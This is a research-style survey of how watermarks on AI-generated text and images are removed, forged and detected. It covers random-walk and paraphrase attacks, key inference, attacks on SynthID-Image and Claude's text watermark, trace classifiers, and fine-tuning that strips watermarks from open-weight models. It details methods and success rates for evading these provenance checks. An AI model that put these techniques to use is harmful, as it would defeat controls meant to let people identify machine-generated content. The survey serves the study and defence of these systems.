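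An attack counted as a success if the final detection score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked texts, and 26% of attacks succeeded. Ten volunteers then compared the edited texts with the originals for up to 20 successful attacks per combination of watermark and editing tool. On average, they found about 60% of the edited texts worse than the originals. Excluding those lowers the success rate to about 10%.

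Both figures are plain averages over 21 pairings, including some that hardly ever worked and that a real attacker would avoid. Averaging over the three watermarks for each kind of edit better shows the range.

| Edit at each step | Watermark removed | Watermark removed and quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| One random word | 26% | 2% |
| One word where the model had many options | 9% | 0% |
| A run of six tokens | 24% | 11% |
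| One sentence | 50% | 25% |
| Several passages at once | 45% | 17% |
| The whole text | 8% | 6% |
| One sentence, then the rest for consistency | 21% | 12% |

The most successful pairing removed the watermark in 75% of cases, or 49% after human review. Neither kind of single-word edit ever defeated Adaptive. Rewriting the whole text had a surprisingly low success rate, apparently because the tool copied most of what it received. Each pass changed only about 140 words in texts of around 650.

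### Traceable texts without a watermark

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that watermarks are far more robust than the theory suggests. Their tracing test only weakly supports this, because mixing is enough to remove a watermark but isn't necessary. If an editor replaces every second word of a 200-word text, the green count can fall to the level of chance while the other hundred words still identify the source. In the study itself, about a quarter of the attacks removed the watermark even though every text stayed traceable.

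The tracing test does refute the idea that the theorem explains these attacks. Within the step limits tested, the walks came nowhere near the settled state in which success is guaranteed, so the attacker has to rely on luck and the weaknesses of a particular scheme. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that the good answers form one connected network, since most halfway mixtures of *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would be a mess. That is a fair objection to the premise, but an attacker with a watermarked *Star Wars* needs only a slightly different version of it.

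The removal rates are the better evidence, but they depend on the judge. Better judges would let fewer damaged texts through, which should raise the share of successes that survive human review. They might also reject more edits and slow the walk, so the net effect is unclear. The cheap judge in these attacks was well behind the best one available in early 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so the 10% figure may not last. It is also rough, because with at most 20 texts per pairing, one reviewer changing their mind can shift that pairing's adjusted rate by several points. Some of the watermarked texts were already poor, including one with more than 250 grammatical errors, and an attack can pass review by repairing such a text.

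The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues used shorter texts, which carry less of the watermark signal, and ignored mild losses of quality. The volunteers in the later study often rejected texts for being slightly worse.

### Paraphrasing

A paraphraser must keep a text's meaning as it rewords it, so it has less freedom than the random walk. Zhang and colleagues describe the early results as mixed, because paraphrases often leave runs of the original words in place or make the text worse. In the tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, a paraphrasing model that reworded several passages at once removed the watermark in 45% of cases, and in 17% it did so with quality intact. Each step took about three and a half minutes, so a full attack of 100 steps on one text would take around six hours.

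That paraphraser was an off-the-shelf model, not trained to defeat watermarks. An attacker could run a similar watermark themselves and train a paraphraser to lower the detection score while keeping the text good. After training it once, they could use it on every later text. Removal rates for off-the-shelf paraphrasers therefore probably understate what such an attacker could do.

### Learning the pattern, and forging it

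An attacker who can query the watermarked model and collect enough of its text can work out much of the secret pattern by counting which words appear more often than expected in a given context. Pang (2024), in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, tested this against a green-list watermark on Llama 2. After collecting 2.2 million tokens, the attacker could forge the watermark 91% of the time. Knowing the pattern also helps with removal, because the attacker knows which words to replace and may not need to edit at random.

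Developers can respond by switching between several secret keys, so that the patterns blur together. With three keys, the forger's success rate fell to 13%, and with more than seven it was close to zero. But using several keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. If an attacker asks for the next word of the same text many times, the keys favor different words and their effects cancel out. The frequencies of the answers then approximate the model's unmarked probabilities, and the attacker can draw words from those. With more than seven keys, this removed the watermark in over 97% of cases. More keys also improved the resulting text, because the estimate of the original probabilities became more accurate. Pang found no number of keys that easily solved both problems, and advises developers to limit how many queries each user can make.

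Public access to the detector also helps attackers, because they can try alternative words and favour those that lower the score. Against the same green-list watermark, this brought the median z down to 1.43, far below the threshold of 4. The text remained about as fluent, as measured by perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to a language model (6.17, against 6.28 for the marked text). Pang also tested a defence that adds random noise to the detector's scores. It reduced successful forgery to 0% and lowered detection accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. It does less against removal, because an attacker without useful feedback can still make random substitutions, and some of those work.

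A watermark that is hard to remove is also easier to misuse. If it survives small edits, a forger can change a word or two in a genuine marked text to make it false, then pass it off as the model's own work. Pang used GPT-4 to do this automatically. About 94% of the altered texts still scored above the detection threshold, and 92 of 100 that Pang checked by hand were fluent and wrong. One altered text said the early computer ENIAC was 1,000 times slower than other calculators instead of 1,000 times faster, and its detection z-score fell only from 4.9 to 4.4.

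Unlike a robust watermark, a cryptographic signature breaks if the text changes at all. A forger therefore can't alter the content unnoticed, but anyone can get rid of the signature by changing a word. Pang suggests using a fragile signature alongside a robust watermark. This would let a reader distinguish an untouched answer from an edited one, though edits that remove the watermark would also break the signature.

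Pang's figures date from October 2024 and come from green-list watermarks and one other early scheme. They show which kinds of access are dangerous, but the rates may be quite different for the systems companies have deployed since.

### How Claude's watermark works

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, the scheme Google uses for Gemini. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* traces the method to an idea that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched in 2022 while at OpenAI.

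The watermark changes only the source of the randomness in Claude's choice of words. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise their source from a record of the game.

The version of SynthID-Text that Dathathri and colleagues published chooses each word through a small tournament. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities and gives each possible word a random-looking score based on the key and the context. Candidates with higher scores eliminate those with lower ones. Because the scores are random, the tournament doesn't favor "overcast" over "grey", or any other word, in the long run.

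The simplest tournament has two candidates and scores of 0 or 1. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time, both draws produce the same word, and the winner scores 1 with probability one half, just as in unmarked text. The rest of the time the candidates differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both words happen to score 0, which makes the probability three quarters. Overall, the winner scores 1 in 62.5% of cases. For any set of possible words with probabilities *p*, the figure is

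1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

Over 200 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey", a detector with the key would find 125 ones on average instead of 100, which gives a z-score of about 3.5. If the model were 95% sure of every word and had one alternative, the average excess would be about 5 and the z-score only 0.7. Reaching the same detection confidence would then take almost 28 times as much text. The real system gathers more evidence by running more rounds for each word, with fresh scores in each, but extra rounds don't help where only one word is possible.

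This explains most of the limits Anthropic describes. The signal is weaker in code and factual passages, and short texts are hard to test reliably. In code, much of the watermark may be in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. If Claude only corrects the grammar in somebody's essay, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't erase Claude's text watermark completely, but that a rewrite replacing every word will. Most real editing falls between these, and Anthropic has published no percentages for it, as Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* points out. The same explainer cites Google's warning that translation can greatly reduce a SynthID-Text detector's confidence. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation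 and mixing with other writing as reasons a detector might miss Claude's text.

Anthropic adds that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but much less so if a student asks Claude for an essay and has another model reword it, because the argument and structure still come from a machine.

### Removal tools that nobody could check

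Removal tools appeared within days of the announcement. By 13 August, one project on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 4,500 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, according to *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (SC Media, 2026). By 19 August, it had more than 14,000, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

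These numbers measure demand for the tools and are weak evidence of whether they work. SC Media noted that many of the tools strip out metadata or hidden characters. That can remove the signed label that Anthropic attaches to image files, but Claude's text watermark consists only of the choice of words, so a tool has to rewrite the text to disturb it. Guillaume Meyer, who built the first version of the most popular tool in about five hours, had admitted by 13 August that its rewriting feature didn't work yet. A few days later, 凤凰网's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *Business Insider*, described the tool as rewriting text as well, but without any guarantee of full removal.

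Meyer told *Business Insider* that he supports labelling but objects to a watermark that treats authorship as all or nothing, because light help from an AI can leave the same kind of trace as full generation. Anthropic agrees that the watermark can't distinguish the two and says it isn't meant to establish authorship.

In August, neither the developers nor their users could test the tools properly, because Anthropic hadn't released a detector. In a post on 14 August, it promised one "soon". Users could see that a tool had changed the words, but they couldn't tell whether enough of the pattern remained for someone with the key to find it.

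Anthropic has since released a detector, but only to selected groups, according to *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (Renascence, 2 September 2026). Anthropic's help page describes the service as a private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, educational organisations, independent researchers and companies that must check their own Claude output under the Act. Anthropic's public checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, covers files but not text. As of 20 November, most people still had no way to test a text, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026).

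Restricting access to the detector clearly improves security. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the average success rate before human review would have been 36% instead of 26% if attackers could have seen the detection score and stopped at its lowest point. Pang's attack with a public detector depended entirely on such feedback. But restricting access also means that a student falsely accused of using Claude can't run the test independently. Researchers with access could now measure how well the removal tools work, but most people who use these tools still can't tell whether they affected the watermark.

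## How often do real attacks remove image watermarks, and what traces do they leave?

The best attacks of 2026 defeat most of the image watermarks researchers have tested them on, and the edited pictures look much like the originals. The attacker usually needs only the picture, not the secret key or access to the detector. But removal tools leave statistical traces, and a classifier trained on a tool's output can recognise that output almost every time.

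### The 2024 contest and UnMarker

In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a watermark-removal contest called "Erasing the Invisible". *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), by the winners Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, describes the rules. The contest had two tracks, each with 300 watermarked images. Entrants in one track knew the watermarking method but not its parameters, while those in the other knew nothing about it. Entries were scored on the share of images that the detector still flagged, at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, and on a combination of eight measures of image quality.

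Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues came fifth out of 65 in the contest, but they report in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) that their method removed the watermark from all 150 test images. The quality loss was 0.13 on the contest's scale, where lower is better. They designed the method for one known scheme, StegaStamp, which hides links in printed photographs.

UnMarker (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) is meant to remove any image watermark. It is a direct distortion attack, which means the attacker edits the pixels themselves. Everyday edits of this kind do little damage to watermarks. In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight watermarks against noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast. On average, the detectors still read 90% to 95% of the hidden message bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

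UnMarker is more targeted. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shapes to fine texture, and Kassis and Hengartner argue that watermarks are in the strengths of these patterns. UnMarker therefore searches for a change that disturbs the strengths a lot but barely alters how the picture looks. For fine texture, it only needs to change pixels. Pixel changes to broad shapes would leave visible flaws, so it uses filters there, as *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), a paper about a defence, explains.

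Tests from 2026 gave conflicting results on how well the removal attack UnMarker works. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese tested it on a watermark that uses Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes to hide a signal in the random noise an image generator starts from. UnMarker defeated the watermark on all 186 marked images they checked. The median change was 0.22 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look and gives 0 for identical images. Cao and colleagues ran UnMarker against a watermark of the same type and could still read 91% of the bits.

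Cropping may explain the gap. *Hide&Seek* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that UnMarker crops the image, and Francati and colleagues found that cropping and resizing can flip about half the code bits of such a watermark. The two teams may have cropped images differently, but neither paper resolves this.

### Redrawing the picture

Regeneration works because the model that redraws the noisy picture learned from unwatermarked ones, so the new detail carries no watermark. The theorems behind regeneration don't cover watermarks that shape the content or layout, and in practice it is weak against them. When Goonatilake and Ateniese ran the regeneration attack of Zhao and colleagues on the pseudorandom-code watermark, it succeeded on only 2 of 186 images. A later attack, CtrlRegen+, starts from much noisier versions of the images and guides the model to keep the layout and colours. It removed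 the same watermark from 334 of 500 images, with a median LPIPS of 0.12.

Redrawing a whole picture also changes areas that hold little of the watermark, so Chen and colleagues redraw only selected pixels. One model ranks the pixels by how much a small change to each would alter the picture's wave patterns and content. A second model redraws the most sensitive pixels one at a time, leaving the most sensitive of these for last because its errors build up as it goes.

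After this attack, detectors found HiDDeN watermarks in none of the images, Stable Signature in 3%, and StegaStamp in 52%. In every test, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error, stayed above 30 decibels, a level that corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range. Reversing the order of redrawing made only a small difference, with StegaStamp detected in 58% of images.

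Chen and colleagues put the attack's hardware rental cost at $1.48 per hundred images, compared with $2.91 for UnMarker, which has to run a new search for every image. A simpler version that redraws whole patches costs $0.99 and usually removes more of the watermark, but damages the image more. Both versions were trained on photographs and work poorly on anime drawings.

### Editing the internal representation

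Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into a compressed representation and then decode that into a picture. A developer can hide a watermark in the starting noise. The steps are roughly reversible, so a detector can run them backwards from the finished picture to estimate the starting noise and check it for the watermark.

Cao and colleagues found that a picture's internal representation resembles its own starting noise more than it resembles unrelated noise. Their attack, MarkNull, uses a public model as a stand-in for the target and adjusts the representation until the resemblance disappears, with a penalty on visible change to keep the picture close to the original. Watermarks that a developer adds to a finished picture have no link to the starting noise, but MarkNull can still weaken them because converting a picture to the internal representation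 and back discards many faint patterns that natural images don't contain.

Cao and colleagues tested the MarkNull attack on 100 images for each of nine watermarking schemes. The average share of correct bits fell from 99.8% to 53.1% across the eight schemes that carry a message. The detection rate for Tree-Ring, which carries no message, fell from 100% to 43%. MarkNull scored highest of nine attacks on the team's composite quality measure, with 3.93 against 3.02 for UnMarker.

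The 53.1% average makes the removal look more complete than it was. With two schemes, only about 42% of the bits were correct, which pulls the average towards 50%. But a defender who flips every bit of such a message gets 58% of them right, as Cao and colleagues point out about other attacks. If every accuracy below 50% is flipped this way, the average rises to about 57%. A watermark can also stay detectable after its message has become unreadable. With the VINE scheme, 65% of the bits still matched. For a 100-bit message, that is three standard deviations above chance, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag it.

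### Google's SynthID-Image

Most of these tests target schemes from research papers, but SynthID-Image is in everyday use. By late 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames across Google's services. It adds the mark after an image is generated, so one system can cover all of Google's current and future image generators. Gowal and colleagues call the mark invisible when outside raters, who see only the marked or the unmarked version of a picture, report flaws equally often in both.

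In Google's threat model, an attacker may want to remove the watermark, forge it so that an incriminating picture seems to come from Google's tools, change the hidden message, or steal the keys or the networks. An attacker who has the same picture with and without the watermark has a large advantage, so Google restricts who can produce such pairs. Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures already in circulation.

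Gowal and colleagues aim only to make watermark removal too expensive at scale. They made sure that SynthID-Image resists weak regeneration, such as passing an image through a simple autoencoder (a network that compresses the image and rebuilds it).

In August 2026 Google announced that users could remove the visible watermark from AI content while the invisible one stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Viewers of a picture without the visible mark therefore depend more on the invisible one.

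The same month, Cao and colleagues reported testing nine attacks on SynthID-Image, using only 20 pictures, all from Google's Imagen 3. Google doesn't publish the detection code, so they asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether each edited picture still had the watermark. The simple autoencoder failed on all 20 pictures, which fits what Gowal and colleagues say about their training. The other eight attacks, including MarkNull and UnMarker, succeeded on all 20. Of those eight, MarkNull preserved quality best, with a composite score of 3.87.

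Twenty pictures are enough to show that the attacks usually worked on pictures of this kind, because an attack with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. The sample is too small to show how well the attacks work on other kinds of pictures, such as logos or pencil sketches. Gemini's answers also don't show how close each picture was to the detection threshold, so a small update to the decoder might reverse some of the results.

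Even so, the test is a setback for Google's aim of making attacks too expensive. A faster version of MarkNull also succeeded on all 20 pictures, taking half a second per picture. At the hardware price that Chen and colleagues use, a hundred pictures would cost about six cents. This version makes no queries to Google's detector, so limits on queries wouldn't stop it.

### Overwriting with a second watermark

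Adding a watermark and removing one both require a change that people can't see but that shifts a detector's output. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, therefore tried using watermarking tools to remove watermarks. They put a second watermark on top of the first in 96 combinations of schemes and image collections.

Watermarks from different schemes can often coexist in one picture. When a second watermark was added to a finished picture, it usually disrupted the first most if it used the same scheme with a different message, presumably because both messages rely on the same features. For StegaStamp and two other schemes, this reduced detection of the first watermark to nearly zero, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest regeneration attacks.

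This attack requires knowing which watermarking scheme a picture carries. Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise eight schemes from the picture alone. It was right for 95% of pictures like those it had trained on and 88% of pictures from a different collection. They then used the classifier to choose the second watermark automatically. The table shows how much of the first watermark remained in 500 images per scheme from the different collection.

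| First watermark | Images in which detectors still found it | Message bits still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal | 3% | 51% |
| Stable Signature | 4% | 54% |
| Video Seal | 5% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 22% | 59% |
| Tree-Ring | 28% | no message |
| ZoDiac | 46% | no message |
| WAM | 86% | 71% |
| RoSteALS | 99% | 75% |

The RoSteALS watermark lost a quarter of its message bits but was still detectable almost every time. A developer could therefore still use it to tell whether a machine made a picture, but not which customer made it.

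The second watermark remains readable in most combinations, with about 99% of its bits correct. This helps someone who wants to claim another person's picture. It is less useful to someone who wants an AI picture to pass for a photograph, because anyone who runs the second scheme's detector will find a watermark.

An attacker can also combine methods. *ProxyEraseAgent* (October 2026) describes an AI agent that plans a series of edits to an image, guided by stand-ins for the detector it can't query. The agent succeeded in 94.8% of attacks across 11 watermarking systems.

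### What removal leaves behind

All of these studies judge an attack by the two conditions of the removal game, a missed watermark and acceptable quality. Goonatilake and Ateniese add forensic stealth as a third, and all three must hold for the same picture. A tool that removed the watermark from only half of the pictures and preserved quality only in the other half would score 50% on each of those two conditions without succeeding on any picture.

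They tested six removal tools: UnMarker, two regeneration attacks, the random walk of Zhang and colleagues, and two tools that edit the image's internal representation. For most tools, they drew on a pool of about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated images. They ran half through the tool, left the other half alone, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They also cropped, compressed, blurred or otherwise edited samples from both groups, so that the classifier couldn't treat ordinary edits as evidence of removal.

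Many of the training pictures had never carried a watermark, but they are still valid training data. In theory, nobody without the key can tell pictures with a pseudorandom-code watermark from clean ones. Running both through the same removal tool can't make them distinguishable, because someone without the key could then tell the originals apart by applying the tool and testing the results. The classifier must therefore be reacting to the changes the tool makes to a picture.

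When set to flag 1% of clean pictures, the classifiers detected between 99.1% and 99.95% of each tool's output. Goonatilake and Ateniese then checked all three conditions for five of the tools, using 150 newly processed pictures per tool.

| Tool | Class | Watermark gone | Quality acceptable | Classifier evaded | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | Direct distortion | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
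| CtrlRegen+ | Regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | Regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | Internal representation | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks in the Sand | Random walk | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 met all three conditions. The code for the sixth tool, Boundary Leakage, wasn't public, so the test covered only pictures that the tool's developers had released. The classifier detected 99.5% of those.

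UnMarker met the usual two conditions every time in this test, but it also failed every time for an attacker who needs deniability. More generally, an attack can evade the watermark detector without achieving the attacker's goal. Evading the detector is enough if a platform runs no other check, but a faked photograph that might influence an election will face closer inspection.

The traces are in the pixels themselves. The classifier did just as well when Goonatilake and Ateniese saved every picture in an uncompressed format of constant size. This removed file size as a clue, which would have been useful because UnMarker's output files averaged 485 kilobytes and clean ones 366. Using the features learned by a classifier for all six tools, they could also identify with 97% accuracy which tool, if any, had processed a picture. This may have been easier because some of the tools worked on different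 collections of pictures. Goonatilake and Ateniese say that removal tools often replace the explicit watermark with an implicit one, and Evennou and Kijak independently reached a similar conclusion in 2026.

### Limits of the trace detectors

Each of these classifiers was trained on thousands of examples from the tool it was meant to detect. The study doesn't show that they would detect a new tool, so a defender needs a copy of each tool or a collection of its output. *RemTraceNet* (2026) reduces the number of examples required, but it also targets the traces of a specified tool.

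Cao and colleagues tried a more general test on MarkNull. They had a diffusion model rebuild the suspect picture and measured how far the copy differed from it, expecting edited pictures to be harder to rebuild. For one scheme, this caught over 90% of edited pictures with few false alarms. For others, the scores of edited and unedited pictures overlapped, especially with the fast version of the attack.

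Ordinary compression can also make the traces harder to detect. When Goonatilake and Ateniese compressed UnMarker's output as a website might, the share of images they detected fell from 99.8% to 75% at the strongest compression they tried. At a stricter threshold, which wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean images, the share fell from 98% to 28%. They suggest training a classifier for a given website's compression, but they haven't tested this.

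False accusations are a more serious problem. Suppose one in every thousand pictures on a platform has been through a removal tool. Among 100,000 pictures, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 99 of the 100 processed pictures and about 1,000 unprocessed ones. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore recommend treating the scores as a reason to look more closely, never as proof.

Innocent pictures that have been through an AI editor may be more likely to be wrongly flagged as attacked. WatermarkAttacker removed almost no watermarks, yet the classifier still caught nearly all of its output, so the classifier must respond to the processing rather than the removal. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested this risk by applying a much lighter version of each generative tool's processing to clean pictures, and the classifiers flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them. They didn't test innocent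 editing as heavy as the attacks. *RemTraceNet* doesn't include such a test either.

Cropping and resizing can erase the pseudorandom-code watermark, and people often make these edits for ordinary reasons. An investigator may be able to tell that somebody cropped a picture but not why. The one-in-750 result covers only five particular tools, so it doesn't show that this watermark is hard to remove without raising suspicion.

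Attackers can also train against a classifier, although this may help them only briefly. Goonatilake and Ateniese gave a simulated attacker full access to the classifier for CtrlRegen+, and small extra changes got 99.97% of the pictures past it. They then trained a new classifier on those pictures, and it separated them almost perfectly from clean ones. When the attacker attacked the new classifier, only 0.35% of the pictures got past, and two more rounds gave 0.63% and 1.38%. They tested only one removal tool and didn't check whether the watermark was still gone. But a picture already online can't change, so a defender can test it again with a better classifier.

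### Can removal leave no trace?

Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that traceless removal is possible under idealised assumptions. They divide a picture into the content *s*, which the attacker must keep, and the fine detail *c*, which the attacker may replace. In clean pictures with content *s*, the detail follows a distribution R_s. Watermarking does not change the content but draws the detail from a different distribution, which depends on the key.

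Suppose the attacker replaces the detail using a random rule that always stays within the quality budget and, for every key, turns the watermarked distribution into exactly R_s. The edited pictures then have the same distribution as clean ones, so no test can tell the two apart, even with the key and unlimited computing power. The watermark detector flags the edited pictures only at its false-positive rate.

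In the simplest example, the watermark uses the key to set 100 bits in a picture's detail that would otherwise be like fair coin tosses. An attacker who knows where these bits are can replace them with new random bits, which removes the watermark and leaves an ordinary picture.

Nobody knows how to build such a rule for a real image generator. It would have to produce detail that is natural for each picture while staying close to the original. The random walk of Zhang and colleagues drifts towards the kind of images its editing tool tends to produce, which may not look like clean pictures to a classifier.

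Goonatilake and Ateniese tried to steer the walk towards clean pictures using two of the attacker's own classifiers, then tested the results with a third that the attacker had never seen. All 30 pictures were of acceptable quality. The attack removed the watermark from 26 of them, and the third classifier flagged all 26. It did not flag the other four, whose watermarks were still detectable.

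## Can a watermark be built into a model so that removing it ruins the model?

The attacks described so far edit finished text and images, but someone who holds a model's weights rarely needs such attacks. The watermarks that Google and Anthropic use are in the sampling code, so if either company published its model's weights, users could leave that code out. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that users of image generators can also skip the step that marks a finished picture, or replace marked starting noise with ordinary noise.

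A watermark for an open-weight model therefore has to change the weights, so that ordinary sampling produces marked output. One such scheme has a proof that removing the mark takes a far larger change than adding it. In later tests, however, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of that mark without reducing quality.

### Random shifts to the output biases

The scheme by Christ and colleagues randomly shifts the last-layer biases of all *n* tokens in the vocabulary. A bias is a fixed number that the model adds to a token's score before turning the scores into probabilities. The shifts come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. A shift of +0.6 makes a token about 1.8 times as likely as before, and a shift of −0.6 makes it a little over half as likely.

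If Δ is the secret list of shifts, *b* the list of original biases and *c* the list in a suspect model, the detector computes the inner product

score = (c − b) · Δ

The detector multiplies the change in each token's bias by that token's shift and adds up the results to get a score. In an untouched copy of the marked model, the changes equal the shifts, so the score is the sum of their squares, about ε²n. If the biases are unrelated to the key, positive and negative products tend to cancel, and the score stays near 0. The detector reports a mark when the score exceeds a set fraction of ε²n, for example half.

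The text detector's sum over distinct tokens approximates the same score without access to *c*, because tokens with positive shifts turn up more often.

### The geometry of the proof

A list of *n* biases is a point in *n*-dimensional space. The original and marked models are about ε√n apart, because each of the *n* coordinates differs by about ε. The detector's threshold sets a flat boundary at right angles to the line between the two points. If the threshold is ε²n/2, the boundary crosses that line at the midpoint. To remove the mark, an attacker has to move the model from the marked point across the boundary.

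An attacker who knew the original could move straight toward it and cross the boundary after a distance of ε√n/2. An attacker who doesn't know where it is can only pick a direction at random. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one, so a step of length *L* brings the attacker only about L/√n closer to the boundary, or, half the time, takes them farther away. Crossing therefore takes a step of the order of εn, or εn/√(log n) with some luck. Christ and colleagues prove that any step of a smaller order has a negligible chance of success. The proof measures lost quality by distance from the original, and a step long enough to cross takes the model far from it.

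With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, adding the mark moves the biases by about 224ε. With natural logarithms, n/√(log n) is about 15,200, so removal takes a change of about 15,200ε, or 68 times as much. This ratio ignores constants, which the theorem doesn't specify. If the boundary is at the midpoint, a random step of 15,200ε would still cross it about 5% of the time, so 68 is only a rough guide to scale.

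### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know the original biases. After seeing the marked ones, the attacker must consider the originals equally likely to lie in any direction from them, at distances that follow the same bell curve as the shifts. In practice, the attacker may know much more. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, observe that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so a developer would have to add them to use the scheme. An attacker would then know that the original values were zero and could remove the mark by deleting the added biases.

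Even where a model does have such biases, an attacker can detect some of them in its ordinary text. A token with a shift of +0.6 appears nearly twice as often as it should, and for a common token a comparison with human writing would show this. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) makes the related criticism that the shifts are the same in every context, so the scheme works like a single fixed green list, which attackers know how to reconstruct.

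Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Adding the same large number to every bias moves the model a long way without changing its probabilities, and therefore its text, but could push the detector's score below the threshold. A developer could easily prevent this by subtracting the average change before computing the score, but the example shows that the proof doesn't guarantee that removing the watermark makes the text worse.

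The guarantee for detection from text is even narrower, covering only attackers who change only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn a successful change to the biases, but they leave a proof to future work. The argument is doubtful because a change to the other weights, unlike a change to the biases, can depend on context.

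The text also needs enough distinct tokens chosen at points where the model had several plausible options. Christ and colleagues estimate that a mark with ε = 0.3 needs about 125 distinct tokens for the guarantee to be meaningful, but most of the responses in their experiments had fewer than 100.

### The first removal tests

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two models from Meta's OPT family, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The models wrote stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens, and another language model graded the results out of 100. Unmarked text scored only about 60. For the smaller model, the detector caught at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more.

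The simulated attacker added fresh random noise to the biases of the larger model. When the noise was as strong as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong and ε = 1, the quality score fell to 0 out of 100, and the detector still flagged about half of the responses. Christ and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to reduce quality to 0 to bring detection down to 50%.

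This is limited evidence because random noise is about the weakest attack the geometry allows. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the attacker has to move the model 112ε towards the original. Noise five times as strong as the watermark typically moves it only about 5ε in that direction, or 4% of the way, while damaging it in thousands of other directions. The detector failed mainly because the damaged models repeated themselves and produced too few distinct tokens to test. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem for an attacker who knows nothing about the original, but doesn't show what happens when the attacker can learn something about it. Christ and colleagues also replaced random tokens in the finished text, and the watermark survived a moderate number of replacements. They did not try fine-tuning.

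### Fine-tuning, merging and compression

Fine-tuning on ordinary text gives the attacker the missing information. If the model gives a token too much probability, training lowers that token's score, which moves the model towards the original. A company that fine-tunes a marked model for customer service may weaken the mark without knowing it exists.

Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark durable if it survives the changes that users commonly make to open-weight models. They tested several marks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including the scheme of Christ and colleagues. Another, GaussMark, adds random noise to weights deeper inside the model. A third, the distilled green list, comes from training a model to imitate a version of itself that samples with green lists, until it favours green words on its own. The table shows the share of 100 texts in which the detector found each mark, at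 a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the marked model | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark | Distilled green list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Merging in equal parts with the unmarked original | 93% | 68% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 67% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 24% | 48% | 35% |
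| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 23% | 29% | 22% |

Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. It hardly affects any of these marks, because it is meant to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. Fine-tuning on web text damages them far more. After 500 steps, the detector found Christ and colleagues' mark in only 24% of texts. Removing most of the mark did not ruin the model, whose text had become slightly more fluent, with a perplexity of 7.1 instead of 7.5.

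Gloaguen and colleagues also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains small additions to the weights. In this test, it did not change the biases. The detector still found Christ and colleagues' watermark in 94% of texts after 500 steps on web text, but in only 62% after 2,500 steps. Apparently the rest of the network had learned to compensate for the unchanged biases. This counts against the idea that an attack on the other weights needs a matching attack on the biases.

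A detection rate of 24% is well above the 5% expected from an unmarked model. If 100 texts were known to come from one model, about 24 flags instead of 5 would be strong evidence that the model was once marked. Fine-tuning therefore removes most of the watermark's value for checking a single essay, but the watermark may still be useful for showing where a model came from.

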